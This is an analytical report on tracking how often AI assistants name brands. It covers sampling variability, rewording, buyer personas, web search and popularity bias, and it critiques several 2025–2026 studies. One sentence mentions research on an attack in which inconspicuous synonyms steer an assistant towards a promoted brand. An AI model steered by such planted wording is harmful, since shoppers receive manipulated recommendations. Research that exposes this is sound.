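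The value of ρ for brand mentions is uncertain. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) has the closest figures. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on his protocol. He analysed answers to 250 questions, each put five times to each of three models, and counted how many of 50 tracked brands each answer named. About 84% of the variation in this count was between combinations of model and question, and only 16% was between runs of the same combination. For five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, put to Gemini, just 7% of the variation was between versions, though with only 50 answers the true share could easily be zero.

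Counting how many brands an answer names is different from checking whether it names Tarn, so neither percentage can be used directly as ρ. But the first suggests that 0.5 may be too low for a panel of varied questions. If ρ is 0.84, ten runs per question would take about 2,760 answers. These would cost about $14 through a programming interface, at the half a cent per answer that Żatuchin assumes. Writing 276 questions that represent what shoppers ask is harder than paying for the answers.

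### The advice to run each question seven times

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per question per day for tracking brands, and eight for tracking sources. They report that with seven runs the standard error of a brand's mention rate on one question falls to 0.081, below 0.10 (10 percentage points). For a brand that the assistant names half the time, however, the formula for the standard error of a proportion gives √(0.25 ÷ 7), or 0.19.

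The paper's appendix gives an average standard error of 0.370 for a single run, across 1,216 combinations of brand, question and assistant. This is lower than the 0.5 for a brand named half the time because in many combinations the assistant names the brand nearly always or hardly ever, so the results vary little between runs. Averaging seven new runs would reduce the standard error to 0.370 ÷ √7, or 0.14.

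Second, the researchers had a computer repeatedly pick seven different answers from the same ten, rather than collecting seven new runs each time. Any two picks share at least four answers, so their averages are bound to be similar. This multiplies the standard error by √((10 − 7) ÷ (10 − 1)), or 0.58, and 0.14 × 0.58 is 0.081, the figure in the paper. The same calculation reproduces the published values for eight runs (0.062) and nine (0.041). With all ten runs the error would be zero, however erratic the assistant was. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound, but their advice to use seven runs depends on them.

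Żatuchin made the same mistake in the first version of his paper, which described a turning point at seven runs. He withdrew that claim after working out that picking from ten answers without replacement gives the same curve for any data. He also withdrew his recommended tiers of 5 to 7, 10 to 12 and 15 to 20 runs, because the numbers behind them came from synthetic data that had replaced the real answers in his analysis. The two papers' agreement on seven runs might have looked like independent confirmation, but the method produced that number in both.

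Reaching a standard error of 0.10 takes 14 new runs for the average brand in the Swiss data and 25 for a brand that the assistant names half the time. After seven runs, the margin of error for the second brand is still about 37 percentage points either way. One day's seven runs can separate a brand that the assistant nearly always names from one it hardly ever names, but they can't make much finer distinctions. Seven runs a day for two weeks gives 98 runs, which lowers the standard error to 0.05 as long as the true rate stays the same.

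Schulte and colleagues also recommend averaging over two to four weeks, which is more useful. Their figures for the longer windows are again too optimistic, because any two 28-day windows in a 45-day series share at least 11 days. A longer window also mixes more real change into the average, so a four-week mention rate may describe a system that no longer exists by the end of the window.

Other researchers no longer recommend one fixed number of runs. Żatuchin now suggests a pilot of about ten runs per question, which a tracker can use to calculate how many runs its comparison needs. One or two runs were enough to tell his 250 questions apart by how many brands the answers named. His best estimate for the five versions of the gift question was 56 runs, but he had too little data to set an upper limit. He tested the method on three datasets that other teams had collected for other purposes,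 none of them about brands, and its predictions were close in 37 of 39 cases.

Sielinski looked at rankings of cited websites in 30 combinations of topic and platform. By one fixed standard of stability, some rankings settled after 40 answers and others never did. He proposes collecting answers until the ranking stops shifting and the differences between the regularly cited sites exceed the typical uncertainty. However, in his earlier paper the intervals for SearchGPT sometimes narrowed and then widened again as answers came in, so he concluded that fixing the number of queries in advance was safer than stopping at the first narrow interval.

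### Which brand comes first

Many companies care more about being at the top of the list than about being on it, but top placement is harder to measure. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, two answers to the same question put different items first 32% of the time. In about 40% of these cases, both answers listed both items but in a different order. A brand can therefore have a steady mention rate and still move in and out of first place.

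They also tested how well a few runs identify the item that an assistant most often puts first. When that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, as it did in about seven in ten cases, eight runs nearly always identified it. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

Suppose an assistant puts Tarn first in 45% of its answers and Velmo first in 40%. It would take about 1,300 runs to reduce the margin of error on that 5-point gap to 5 points. Giving both percentages with their margins of error is more honest than declaring a winner, and few companies would lose anything by not knowing which brand is narrowly ahead.

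More runs on one assistant also can't replace runs on another. For a question about folk sports in the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every answer. Perplexity never mentioned it and listed the same three other sports every time. Anyone who tested only Perplexity would have seen consistent answers and no sign that the other two disagreed. Disagreement this complete occurred in only 14 of the 200 questions, but on average the lists differed clearly more between assistants than between runs of the same one. Changing the country made much less difference than changing the assistant.

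Differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how consistent the answers were, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. Answers to opinion questions were less consistent than answers to factual ones, which makes product recommendations harder to measure. The 50 questions that the researchers wrote themselves got more consistent answers than the 150 they took from existing collections, 100 of which came from records of people's chats with ChatGPT. A panel of questions written by a vendor or marketing department may likewise make an assistant look more consistent than it is for real shoppers.

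## Questions written by real people, and changes of wording

Trackers often write one question for each thing shoppers want to know, but shoppers ask it in many ways. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how much this matters. In one, the same four headphone brands kept appearing even though 142 people had each worded the question differently. In the other, changes as small as writing "top" instead of "best" replaced more than half of the recommended brands on average.

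### The SparkToro study

Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, expected tracking AI recommendations to prove pointless. He tested this with Patrick O'Donnell, co-founder of the tracking company Gumshoe.ai, and they published the results in January 2026. In November and December 2025, about 600 volunteers put 12 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Overviews (or AI Mode, if no overview appeared) and pasted the answers into survey forms. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, this produced 2,961 answers, or 60 to 100 per question on each assistant. The topics included chef's knives, cancer hospitals, science fiction novels and Volvo dealerships in Los Angeles.

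Two answers to the same question contained the same list less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order about 0.1% of the time. In a talk published as SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Fishkin said you would have to ask Google's AI Mode 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get it in the same order. This probably overstates how rare repeats are. If any two answers have a 1 in 124 chance of matching, 16 answers are enough to expect about one match, because they form 120 pairs. About 54 answers are enough to expect one match in the same order.

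Requiring two whole lists to match is also a very strict test. Suppose an assistant always names four headphone brands and adds each of seven others half the time, at random. Two answers match only if they agree on all seven, and the probability of that is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128.

Leading brands had fairly high mention rates in the study. Magazine Manager's *Rolling The AI Dice* reports that the top three averaged 73% on Claude, 68% on Google and 64% on ChatGPT. Fishkin accepts mention rate as a measure, but because the brands' positions in the list kept changing, he says that any tool offering a "ranking position in AI" is "full of baloney". His criticism is fair for a brand's position in a single answer, but with enough runs it is possible to estimate the share of answers that put a brand first. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues usually found one clear leader.

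The study was not peer reviewed, and neither author is a data scientist, according to Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools*. Fishkin disclosed that Gumshoe sells tracking. The volunteers used their own accounts with their usual settings, which is closer to real use than a fresh session but makes it impossible to tell how much of the variation came from chance and how much from differences between users.

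### 142 ways to ask about headphones

In the second part of the study, 142 volunteers each wrote their own question about headphones for a family member who travels. The researchers collected 994 answers, an average of seven per question. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55–77% of them. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that the brands changed when the need changed, for example to gaming or podcasting.

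The questions had an average similarity score of 0.081, which Fishkin compared to the resemblance between kung pao chicken and peanut butter. Peec AI, in a sponsored article, found much higher similarity among 288 questions that Fishkin's followers had written about two needs. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found that 88–92% of the pairs about the same need scored above 0.50, where 1 means identical. Even if the rest of those pairs had the lowest possible score of −1, the average for pairs about the same need would be at least 0.32, so the two scores can't be measuring the same thing. The most likely explanation is that SparkToro's score reflects shared words more than shared meaning.

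Real people's questions differ in content as well as wording. For SparkToro's *Why Everyone Prompts AI Differently (Even When They Want the Same Thing)*, an employee asked eight friends to look for a local children's basketball league. One told ChatGPT to act as a youth coach and asked for a league that would nurture her son. Another gave a ZIP code and an age range, and a third forgot to say where she lived. A good answer to one of these questions might be a poor answer to another.

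The figures in the 55–77% range are also averages over all the wordings. If Sony appeared in every answer to two thirds of the questions and never in the rest, its average would be 67%, but a tracker using only one of the questions would report either 100% or 0%. Researchers need to compare wordings to find out how far a single one can mislead.

### When small changes replace most of the list

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*. All four authors work at the company Unusual, and they present the paper as a challenge to commercial tracking. They started with about 20 questions on business software, professional services and consumer products, and wrote about five variants of each. They ran every variant 20 times on each of three model configurations, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic,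 through the API with web search on. This gave about 6,000 answers. For comparison, they ran 50 unaltered questions 30 times each on four configurations, for another 6,000. Two other models read each answer, and a brand counted only if both judged that the answer recommended it.

| Two answers to | Average overlap in recommended brands |
|---|---|
| The same question, same configuration | 50–61% |
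| The same question, OpenAI against Anthropic | 33% |
| Questions reworded with the same meaning | 28.8% (interval 21.5–36.1%) |
| Questions with a different country, language or level of detail | 13.5% (interval 9.8–17.5%) |

The same-meaning variants replaced a word with a synonym or turned a question into a request, such as "recommend a CRM" instead of "what are the best CRMs?" (a CRM is software for managing customer relationships). These changes altered the list about as much as switching from one company's model to the other's. Letting the models reason for longer changed the overlap by no more than 5 points.

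The last row is weaker evidence of instability. It includes pairs such as "best CRM in the UK" and "best CRM in Germany", or a request for any CRM and a request for a CRM suited to a software startup with under 50 people. An assistant that gave the same list for all of these would be ignoring what the buyer had said.

Wording can have even larger effects when someone chooses it to promote a brand. *Sales Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack in which an inconspicuous synonym steers an assistant towards a brand. Jack and colleagues report that a brand's mention rate shifted by as much as 78 percentage points. That is a worst case on older models, and ordinary rewording should matter much less.

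### Stable brands in unstable lists

The headphone result is compatible with the 28.8% overlap because it covers only four famous brands, while the overlap is calculated from whole lists. Suppose each answer names seven brands, and each of the four famous ones appears independently in two thirds of the answers. Two answers will share about 1.8 of the famous brands on average (4 × ⅔ × ⅔). If they share no other brands, their overlap is 1.8 ÷ (14 − 1.8), or 15%. If they also share one lesser-known brand, it is 25%. The two studies also covered different products, so some of the contrast may arise because the headphone market has a few very well-known brands.

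The overlaps can be turned into a rough value for ρ, the measure from the last section of how alike repeated runs are, this time among different wordings of one need. If all lists are equally long, an overlap of 50–61% means that two runs of one wording share 67–76% of their brands. An overlap of 28.8% means that two wordings share 45%. Then:

ρ = (share in common within a wording − share in common between wordings) ÷ (1 − share in common between wordings)

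This gives (0.67 − 0.45) ÷ 0.55, or 0.40, at the low end and (0.76 − 0.45) ÷ 0.55, or 0.56, at the high end. The estimate is rough because the repeated questions differed from the reworded ones. But a ρ of 0.5 would mean that ten runs of a single wording give less information about a need than two runs with different wordings.

Jack and colleagues go further and call mention tracking "structurally unstable". They argue that a larger panel won't solve the problem because people can phrase a question in far more ways than any tracker could cover. This argument is unconvincing because a random sample of 1,000 people can represent a country of any size, and the same is true of wordings, although a random sample of wordings is hard to get. They also say that the choice of wording makes week-to-week changes impossible to interpret. But a tracker can hold the wording constant by repeating it every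 week, though a rise on one wording may not occur on others.

Peec AI reaches the more reassuring conclusion that mentions hold steady as long as a question's meaning does. The company sells tracking, so this conclusion suits its business. It ran the volunteers' questions more than 17,000 times, and generated over 1,000 further questions by changing 54 originals in small steps. The average mention rate dropped sharply only when two questions were quite different in meaning. However, this average covers all the brands that the original question produced, so it can stay level while some brands rise and others fall. Mention rates usually cover questions that name no brand and ask for a recommendation, such as "best CRMs for a small remote team", and Peec AI found that wording mattered most for these.

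In the same data, prompts that asked for a list or used terse keywords also produced up to 20% more brands than open-ended questions. Fishkin says that tracking tools often ask for the "top five", while real users almost never specify a number. A panel full of requests for a fixed number could therefore give a wrong estimate of how many brands a shopper normally sees.

### Crowded and narrow markets

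Some markets may be easier to track because the assistant has fewer brands to choose from. In Fishkin's data, the answers named only nine Volvo dealerships in greater Los Angeles but more than 200 science fiction novels. Mike Sonders, founder of Contender, an AI search tool for marketers, examined this for business software in *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility*, published by Search Engine Land. He ran 12 questions 100 times each on ChatGPT's free website, logged out and with a different IP address each time. Six questions were about crowded categories, such as accounting software, and six about narrow ones, such as software that detects unusual user behaviour.

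A single answer named about 10 brands on average, and 100 answers to the same question named 44 different brands in total. About five of these appeared in at least 80% of the answers. In narrow categories, 21% of the brands appeared that often, compared with 7% in crowded categories. In the crowded categories, 72% of the brands appeared in fewer than 20% of the answers.

Sonders concludes that a small company has a better chance in a narrow category. The percentages make the advantage look larger than it is, because crowded categories produced about twice as many brands. If crowded categories averaged roughly 59 brands and narrow ones 29, about four brands would reach the 80% level in a crowded category and about six in a narrow one. Sonders also chose the categories by how many brands ChatGPT associated with them, which partly explains the difference in the total number of brands.

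Half of Sonders's questions named a job and a task, such as a head of finance who needs accurate reports. These questions produced 42 brands on average, compared with 46 for the plain versions. He had expected the extra detail to narrow the choice more. The brands themselves may still differ between the two versions, even though the numbers are similar.

### What the assistant knows about the buyer

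*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants recommend different brands to different buyers. Each question began with a line such as "I'm a…" followed by one of ten buyer descriptions, including a US founder without outside funding, a finance manager in Germany and a small-business owner in London. The study used up to eight questions, ran each combination of question and buyer ten times and collected 2,000 answers. The sets of brands from two batches of runs overlapped by 42–51% when the buyer stayed the same and by 22–35% when the buyer changed.

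*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of about 37,000 runs, sorted 533 brands into five levels of prominence. Changing the description of the buyer replaced 20–29% of the market leaders but 39–75% of the mid-market brands. These figures have no same-buyer comparison for each level, so they include brands that would have changed between runs anyway and are a poor guide to how much the buyer's description matters to a mid-market company.

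The experiment can't isolate the effect of country either, because the buyers also differed in job, industry and company size. Country probably matters where the products are local. The German finance manager's options included DATEV and lexoffice, two German products. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found only a small effect of country, but most of their questions weren't about products.

An assistant can also learn about a buyer from earlier messages or saved memories, but there is less evidence on this. Jack and colleagues cite work by Kantharuban and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots recommended different universities and neighbourhoods when users revealed their identity, directly or through hints. The marketing agency Seer Interactive studied 26 business leaders for *How Professionals Actually Use AI at Work* and found that they told assistants their role, company size and existing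 software. A line about the buyer at the start of a question only approximates months of chat history, which could have a larger or smaller effect on brand recommendations.

### Records of real chats

The best source of realistic questions would be those people have already asked, but the companies that hold them rarely release the text. In a large study of ChatGPT use, software categorized the messages and the researchers never saw them, according to Harvard D3, a research institute. The example prompts in OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* are all synthetic. Such studies can help in deciding how much weight to give a topic, but not how to word a question about it.

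Outside researchers can use existing collections of real chats, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did. They can also buy commercial browsing records, though custom data can cost thousands of dollars. SparkToro sells cheaper estimates of the topics people prompt about, with example questions, but says it isn't certain that these are the questions people ask most.

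Records of real use can also show what users do after an assistant answers. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) compared users' assistant sessions with their later browsing. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who hadn't recently engaged with it, the rate at which they discovered the brand's own website rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points after a neutral mention. The researchers can't fully rule out that some users were already becoming interested in the brand, but the gap is a good reason to record recommendations separately from other mentions.

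### What a realistic panel should contain

A panel for cordless vacuums should start with a list of needs, such as removing dog hair, cleaning stairs or spending under £150. For each need, the tracker should describe the situation to people who might buy a vacuum and have them write the question. Fishkin's method is easy to copy with a broader group than his followers, who may not write like ordinary shoppers. The tracker should keep details such as the size of the flat or the vacuum the person already owns, and should include requests for a "top five" only as often as real shoppers make them.

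With a budget of 300 runs, running ten wordings of each of 30 needs once will usually give a better picture of the market than running 30 wordings ten times each. Repeating a small part of the panel is still useful for measuring how much the answers vary by chance. Each need should be weighted by how often people ask about it, as far as this can be estimated from chat records.

A question that changes the country, budget or type of buyer belongs under a separate need, even if the wording is almost identical. Peec AI gives the example of searches for car rental in Charleston and in Charlestown, which its software scored as 95% similar. Solis warns that panels often miss local competitors, so each country needs its own questions and competitor list. Most runs can use fresh sessions, while a smaller group of volunteers asks the same questions from their own accounts to show whether saved memories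 change the answers.

The tracker should also publish the mention rate for each need next to the overall average. A brand with an average of 50% might appear in half the answers to every question, or in all the answers about dog hair and none about stairs, and its owner would want to respond differently in each case.

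## Answers with and without web search

Most of the experiments described so far let the assistant search the web, so the brands in its answers could have come from model memory, the pages it found, or both. Researchers can try to separate the two by asking the same questions with search available and with search turned off, which leaves the assistant only its memory. The difference matters to companies because new web pages can influence an assistant that searches, while model memory changes only when the developer updates the model.

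### How often assistants search

ChatGPT searches the web for most commercial questions but few informational ones. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 80 questions from real users and found that ChatGPT had sent search queries for 18 of the 23 commercial questions (78%) and 2 of the 55 informational ones (4%). Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of Aiso, which sells software for measuring brands in AI search. For its *ChatGPT Grounding Study*, another vendor, cloro, tested 50 commercial and 50 informational questions in ten countries in August 2026. ChatGPT searched in 268 of 310 answers to commercial questions (86.5%) and 3 of 324 answers to informational ones (0.9%). More than a quarter of the requests failed, which could bias these rates if searching made failure more likely.

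Searches are much rarer across everything people ask. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed chats donated by 310 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT searched the web for 42,273 of its 690,754 replies, or 6.1%. The share rose over time, so the current rate is probably higher. Similarweb, a web-traffic company, found citations in 7% of US ChatGPT responses, according to Graphite's *Five Percent*.

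The overall search rates can be low while the commercial ones are high because few conversations are about buying. If 6.9% of conversations show an intention to buy, as in the SparkToro panel, and cloro's two rates apply, ChatGPT would search in 0.069 × 86.5% + 0.931 × 0.9%, or about 7%, of conversations. This is close to the overall rates partly by luck, since people also ask about news and other subjects that lead to searches.

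Tracking data can make searches look more common than they are. Graphite, a marketing firm, examined data from four tracking tools and a scraping company and found citations in nearly every response. When Graphite itself collected logged-out ChatGPT answers to comparison questions, 58% showed signs of a search. cloro acknowledges that its own earlier figure came from purely commercial questions and a setting that opted into search. A tracker with such a setting will miss the answers that some shoppers get when the assistant doesn't search.

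How often an assistant searches the web also depends heavily on the model. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts on varied subjects to four models through their APIs. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Each company's instructions to its model about when to search may explain part of the difference. The researchers tested this by swapping the published instructions of three OpenAI models. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched for 634 prompts, and with those of GPT-5.3-chat it searched for 478. GPT-5.3-chat rose only from 140 to 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so most of the difference between these two lay in the models themselves.

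A company can therefore change how often its assistant searches without telling anyone. MediaPost's *search fills the gaps for ai chat* reports that Semrush found the share of ChatGPT sessions with search varied between 15% and 66.3%, and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. Search Engine Land describes the data as US browsing records from October 2024 onwards. A session can contain several questions, so these percentages are not comparable with the 6.1% of replies above, but they show that a search rate measured in one season may be wrong by the next.

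### Popular brands with search on and off

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri of the Politecnico di Milano tested whether web search helps small brands by finding companies that the model has little information about (*The Popular Get More Popular*, 2026). On 14 October 2026, they put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar through APIs. The questions came from common and rare Google searches in four sectors: insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. A typical question was "Which motorbike liability insurance should I choose?"

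The researchers asked three assistants 80 questions, each on its own and after each of three short descriptions of a buyer. They ran each of these four versions ten times with web search on and ten times with it off on every assistant, which gave 19,200 answers. Another model extracted the brand names, and the researchers merged different spellings of the same brand by hand. They kept the 1,176 brands that at least one assistant had named five or more times within a sector.

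As a measure of popularity, they used the number of times a month that people in Italy search for the brand's name on Google. They then fitted a straight line through the brands:

expected mention rate = constant + slope × log₁₀(1 + monthly Google searches)

Each increase of 1 in the logarithm corresponds to roughly ten times as many searches, so the slope is how many percentage points the mention rate rises when a brand is ten times as popular. A slope of zero would mean no popularity bias, that is, no tendency to name well-known brands more often than little-known ones.

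Web search did not reduce the average advantage of popular brands. A tenfold increase in a brand's monthly searches was associated with a mention rate 0.87 points higher with web search off and 0.89 points higher with it on, a difference of 0.02 points (95% interval −0.03 to 0.07). By these figures, a brand with 100,000 monthly searches has a mention rate 1.74 points higher than a brand with 1,000 when web search is off, and 1.78 points higher when it is on.

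A difference of under 2 points can matter because most of these brands can come up in only a few answers. The sport sector has 20 questions, one of them about padel rackets. A company that makes only padel rackets would have a mention rate of 5% even if every answer to that question named it. The least popular fifth of brands had average rates below 1%, and the most popular fifth had between 1.2% and 5.3%, depending on the assistant. Among brands whose website the researchers knew, the assistants named the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the sector.

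This doesn't prove that the assistants treat small brands unfairly. Popular companies may make better products, and many of them sell more kinds of products. Adidas, for example, was among the most-named brands for both trekking shoes and padel rackets. Google searches also measure a brand's overall fame, so Zara counts as a very popular brand in answers about men's perfume, although most people who search for it are probably looking for clothes. Monaco and colleagues suggest comparing the recommendations with an independent list of suitable products, which would be a better test of fairness.

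### What the average slope conceals

The overall slope combines twelve assistant-sector pairs, and search changed the slope considerably in some of them. The table gives each pair's slope with search off and then on. An asterisk marks differences that remained statistically significant after correction for testing twelve pairs.

| Sector | GPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.71 → 1.52* | 2.95 → 3.25 | 0.06 → 0.97* |
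| Fashion and beauty | 1.09 → 0.91 | 1.11 → 1.08 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Sport | 1.41 → 1.10 | 1.38 → 1.38 | 0.79 → 0.45* |
| Travel | 0.70 → 0.54* | 1.04 → 1.06 | 0.21 → 0.31 |

With search off, Perplexity almost never named an insurer, so its popularity bias in insurance was close to zero. Search led it to name insurers, and to name popular ones more often than others. But in sport, search nearly halved Perplexity's slope. Neither change is visible in the average over all twelve pairs.

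Monaco and colleagues also plot how much each brand's mention rate changed on each assistant when search was on. The points scatter around a nearly flat line, and 34 of the 3,567 lie beyond the edge of the chart, but the paper doesn't give the size of a typical change. Some of the scatter must be chance, because many brands come up in only one or two questions, and each question has 40 answers per assistant with search on and 40 with search off. If a brand appears in about 30% of the answers to one question, the difference between the two conditions has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The audit therefore measures the average slope much better than it measures the effect of search on a single brand.

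Gemini's results are a weak test of search, because it searched in only 44% of the calls in which it could, compared with 98% for GPT and 100% for Perplexity. Its slope was 0.95 in the calls where it searched and 1.34 with search off. This difference doesn't show that searching reduces popularity bias, because Gemini chose when to search. Its slope over all search-on calls was 1.37, so the calls without a search must have had a slope of roughly (1.37 − 0.44 × 0.95) ÷ 0.56, or 1.7. That is steeper than with search off, even though Gemini answered from memory in both cases, probably because it tended to skip the search when the question already favoured well-known brands.

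The slopes were 1.05 and 1.08 with a minimum of ten mentions instead of five, and 1.34 and 1.35 with a separate list of brands for each assistant. The size of the bias thus depends on which brands are counted, but in each version it was about the same with search on and off. Every version leaves out brands with fewer than five mentions, so the audit would have missed 500 small companies if search had introduced each of them only once.

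The interval from −0.03 to 0.07 is probably too narrow as well. The researchers calculated it by resampling brands, so it doesn't allow for the chance that another set of 80 questions would have given a different result. They resampled questions for most of their other intervals.

### Where the named brands come from

When GPT answered with search on, it often included popular brands in its searches from the start. The API returns GPT's searches in order, so Monaco and colleagues could check which brands were in the first one, before GPT had received any results. In travel, the first search contained 45% of the mentions of the most popular fifth of brands, compared with 7% for the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The differences in the other two sectors were not significant.

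None of the questions named a brand, and the API calls had no account history or saved memories, so the brand names in GPT's first search must have come from the model. This is stronger evidence than the note-taking example from Search Engine Journal, where some of the names could have come from the user's account.

*What Drives AI Citations?* asked the model behind ChatGPT, with search off, which brands it would recommend for each of 651 questions about home internet in the US, then asked it the same questions with search on. When the model had recommended a brand from memory for a question, ChatGPT included that brand in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands.

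How often an assistant adds brand names to its search queries depends on the market and the assistant. In the home-internet study, 28% of ChatGPT's queries contained a brand that the user had not named, compared with 5% of Gemini's. For 55 questions about proposal software for architects and engineers, ChatGPT's share was only 3%. The model could name few of those vendors without searching, so it took their names from a first round of results. A small vendor in such a market depends on appearing in that first round, usually on somebody else's page.

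Monaco and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question and found that answers with more similar search queries also named more similar brands. The relationship was almost as strong as for the sources, and it remained when the researchers deleted all brand names from the queries. They had expected the brands to depend so much on memory that the queries would hardly matter. The correlation doesn't show that the queries affect the brands, however, since a model that leans towards cheap brands in one run may both search for low prices and name cheap brands.

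They also looked for each named brand in the web pages that the assistant returned as sources. They found it in at least one source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions, 97.3% of Perplexity's and 60.9% of Gemini's. For another 24.9% of Gemini's mentions, they couldn't read all the sources. Of all the mentions they checked, 36.2% were supported only by third-party pages, such as reviews, so a citation rate for the brand's own website would miss them. A match doesn't show that the assistant got the brand from the source, because it may already have searched for the brand by name.

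The home-internet study, *What Drives AI Citations?*, found much weaker support for brands in the cited sources than Monaco and colleagues did. When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page named it either in 46% of cases. The difference may be partly because Monaco and colleagues checked only answers with a search, while 31% of the ChatGPT answers in the home-internet study had no citations at all. ChatGPT also read far more pages than it cited, about 26 compared with 3, so the brand may have been on a page that it read but did not cite. The two studies also used different models and markets. An auditor who wants to know whether a brand came from the web needs at least the full list of retrieved pages.

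### Buyer profiles

The three buyer descriptions in the Milan audit reduced popularity bias slightly. In insurance, the first described a parent buying a policy for the first time who wanted to spend as little as possible. The second described the same parent, but happy to pay more for quality. The third described a new driver who wanted to spend as little as possible. The other sectors had similar profiles, except that the second buyer wanted value for money.

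Without a profile, the slope was 0.98 points per tenfold rise in Google searches. It fell to 0.80 with the first profile and 0.85 with the second. With the third it was 0.89, which was not significantly different from 0.98. These figures combine the answers with web search on and off.

Monaco and colleagues suggest that an assistant can't just list the best-known names when it has to match a budget. The search queries fit this explanation. In fashion, sport and travel, 86–96% of the calls with a low-budget profile used a price word in at least one query, compared with 25–46% of the calls without a profile. But the slope would also fall if the assistants named fewer brands per answer with the same mix of popular and unpopular brands. An 18% drop in every brand's mention rate would lower it from 0.98 to 0.80.

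The effect was also uneven, as only 12 of the 36 comparisons by assistant, sector and profile were significant. The slope was lower with the profile in 11 of those 12. In sport, the profile of a parent on a tight budget who had just taken up exercise lowered GPT's slope from 1.64 to 1.04 and Gemini's from 2.02 to 1.19. In insurance, the profile of a buyer willing to pay for quality raised GPT's slope from 0.91 to 1.59 but lowered Gemini's from 3.56 to 2.22.

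Buyer profiles slightly changed which sources the assistants used. Two answers from the same assistant shared 23–39% of their sources when the profile was the same, and about 7 percentage points less when it was different. Gemini also searched the web less often when given a profile, in 37–42% of calls compared with 61% without one. A tracker that adds buyer profiles to its questions may therefore change how much the answers rely on the model's memory rather than web search.

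### When an assistant cites the brand's own site

The Milan audit examines whether search favours popular brands as a group. Tannenbaum instead measured how often an assistant named a particular brand, depending on what its search found. He used 34,960 answers that Aiso had collected from GPT and Gemini between June and September 2026 for 75 customer projects. None of the questions contained the customer's name. For each answer, he recorded whether the sources included the customer's website and whether the assistant had used the customer's name in a search query.

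| What the assistant did | GPT answers naming the brand | Gemini answers naming the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cited its site nor searched for its name | 2.8% (438 of 15,524) | 3.8% (524 of 13,801) |
| Cited its site only | 49.0% (866 of 1,769) | 58.4% (1,995 of 3,415) |
| Searched for its name only | 64.4% (38 of 59) | 84.8% (28 of 33) |
| Did both | 91.4% (117 of 128) | 100% (231 of 231) |

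Much of this contrast could come from differences between the questions. An assistant is more likely both to cite a vacuum company's site and to name the company when asked about vacuums than when asked about carpets. Tannenbaum therefore compared repeated runs of the same question on the same assistant. He used the questions for which some runs cited the customer's site and others did not, 499 on GPT and 558 on Gemini. He left out runs in which the assistant searched for the brand by name. In runs with a citation, the mention rate was on average 40 percentage points higher on GPT and 49 points higher on Gemini.

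How often GPT had named the brand in earlier runs of the question also mattered. If GPT had named the brand in fewer than 10% of those runs, it named the brand in 25.1% of answers that cited the brand's site and 0.9% of answers that didn't. If GPT had named the brand in at least half of the earlier runs, it named the brand in 82.0% of answers that cited the site and 32.0% of those that didn't.

Tannenbaum combines these findings in what he calls a stage model. A simplified version is:

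chance of a mention ≈ base rate + (1 − base rate) × chance of finding evidence × chance that the answer then names the brand

The base rate is how often the assistant would name the brand anyway, estimated from earlier runs. In an invented example, Velmo has a base rate of 10%. In the other 90% of answers, the search finds a page supporting Velmo 30% of the time, and half of those answers then name it. Its chance of a mention is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 23.5%. Doubling the chance of finding such a page would raise this to 37%. If Tarn has a base rate of 80%, the same improvement would raise its chance only from 83% to 86%. A well-known brand has less to gain from search because the assistant already names it most of the time.

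He tested a statistical model with similar inputs on the latest 30% of the answers. Such tests often use a score called AUC, the probability that the model rates a random answer that names the brand above a random answer that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. For GPT, the model scored 0.937 using past mentions alone and 0.963 with citations and search queries added. Most of its predictive power came from the brand's history. The citations and queries are known only once the assistant has answered, so they can help explain a result but not forecast it.

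### Why the citation may not cause the mention

Getting its site cited may not gain a company 40 points, because the assistant chooses the sources and writes the answer in the same run, and a tendency to recommend the brand can affect both. Suppose ChatGPT leans towards Velmo in 40% of its runs, and in those runs it names Velmo and links to Velmo's site. ChatGPT then names Velmo in all of the answers that cite the site and none of the others, a difference of 100 points. Yet if Velmo took its site offline, ChatGPT would still name it in 40% of the runs.

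Comparing runs of the same question doesn't solve this, because the assistant's preference can vary from run to run. Leaving out runs in which the assistant searched for the brand by name removes only one form of the problem. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that ChatGPT was also more likely to cite websites that its model had recommended from memory, with odds 1.6 times those of other websites at the same position in its search results.

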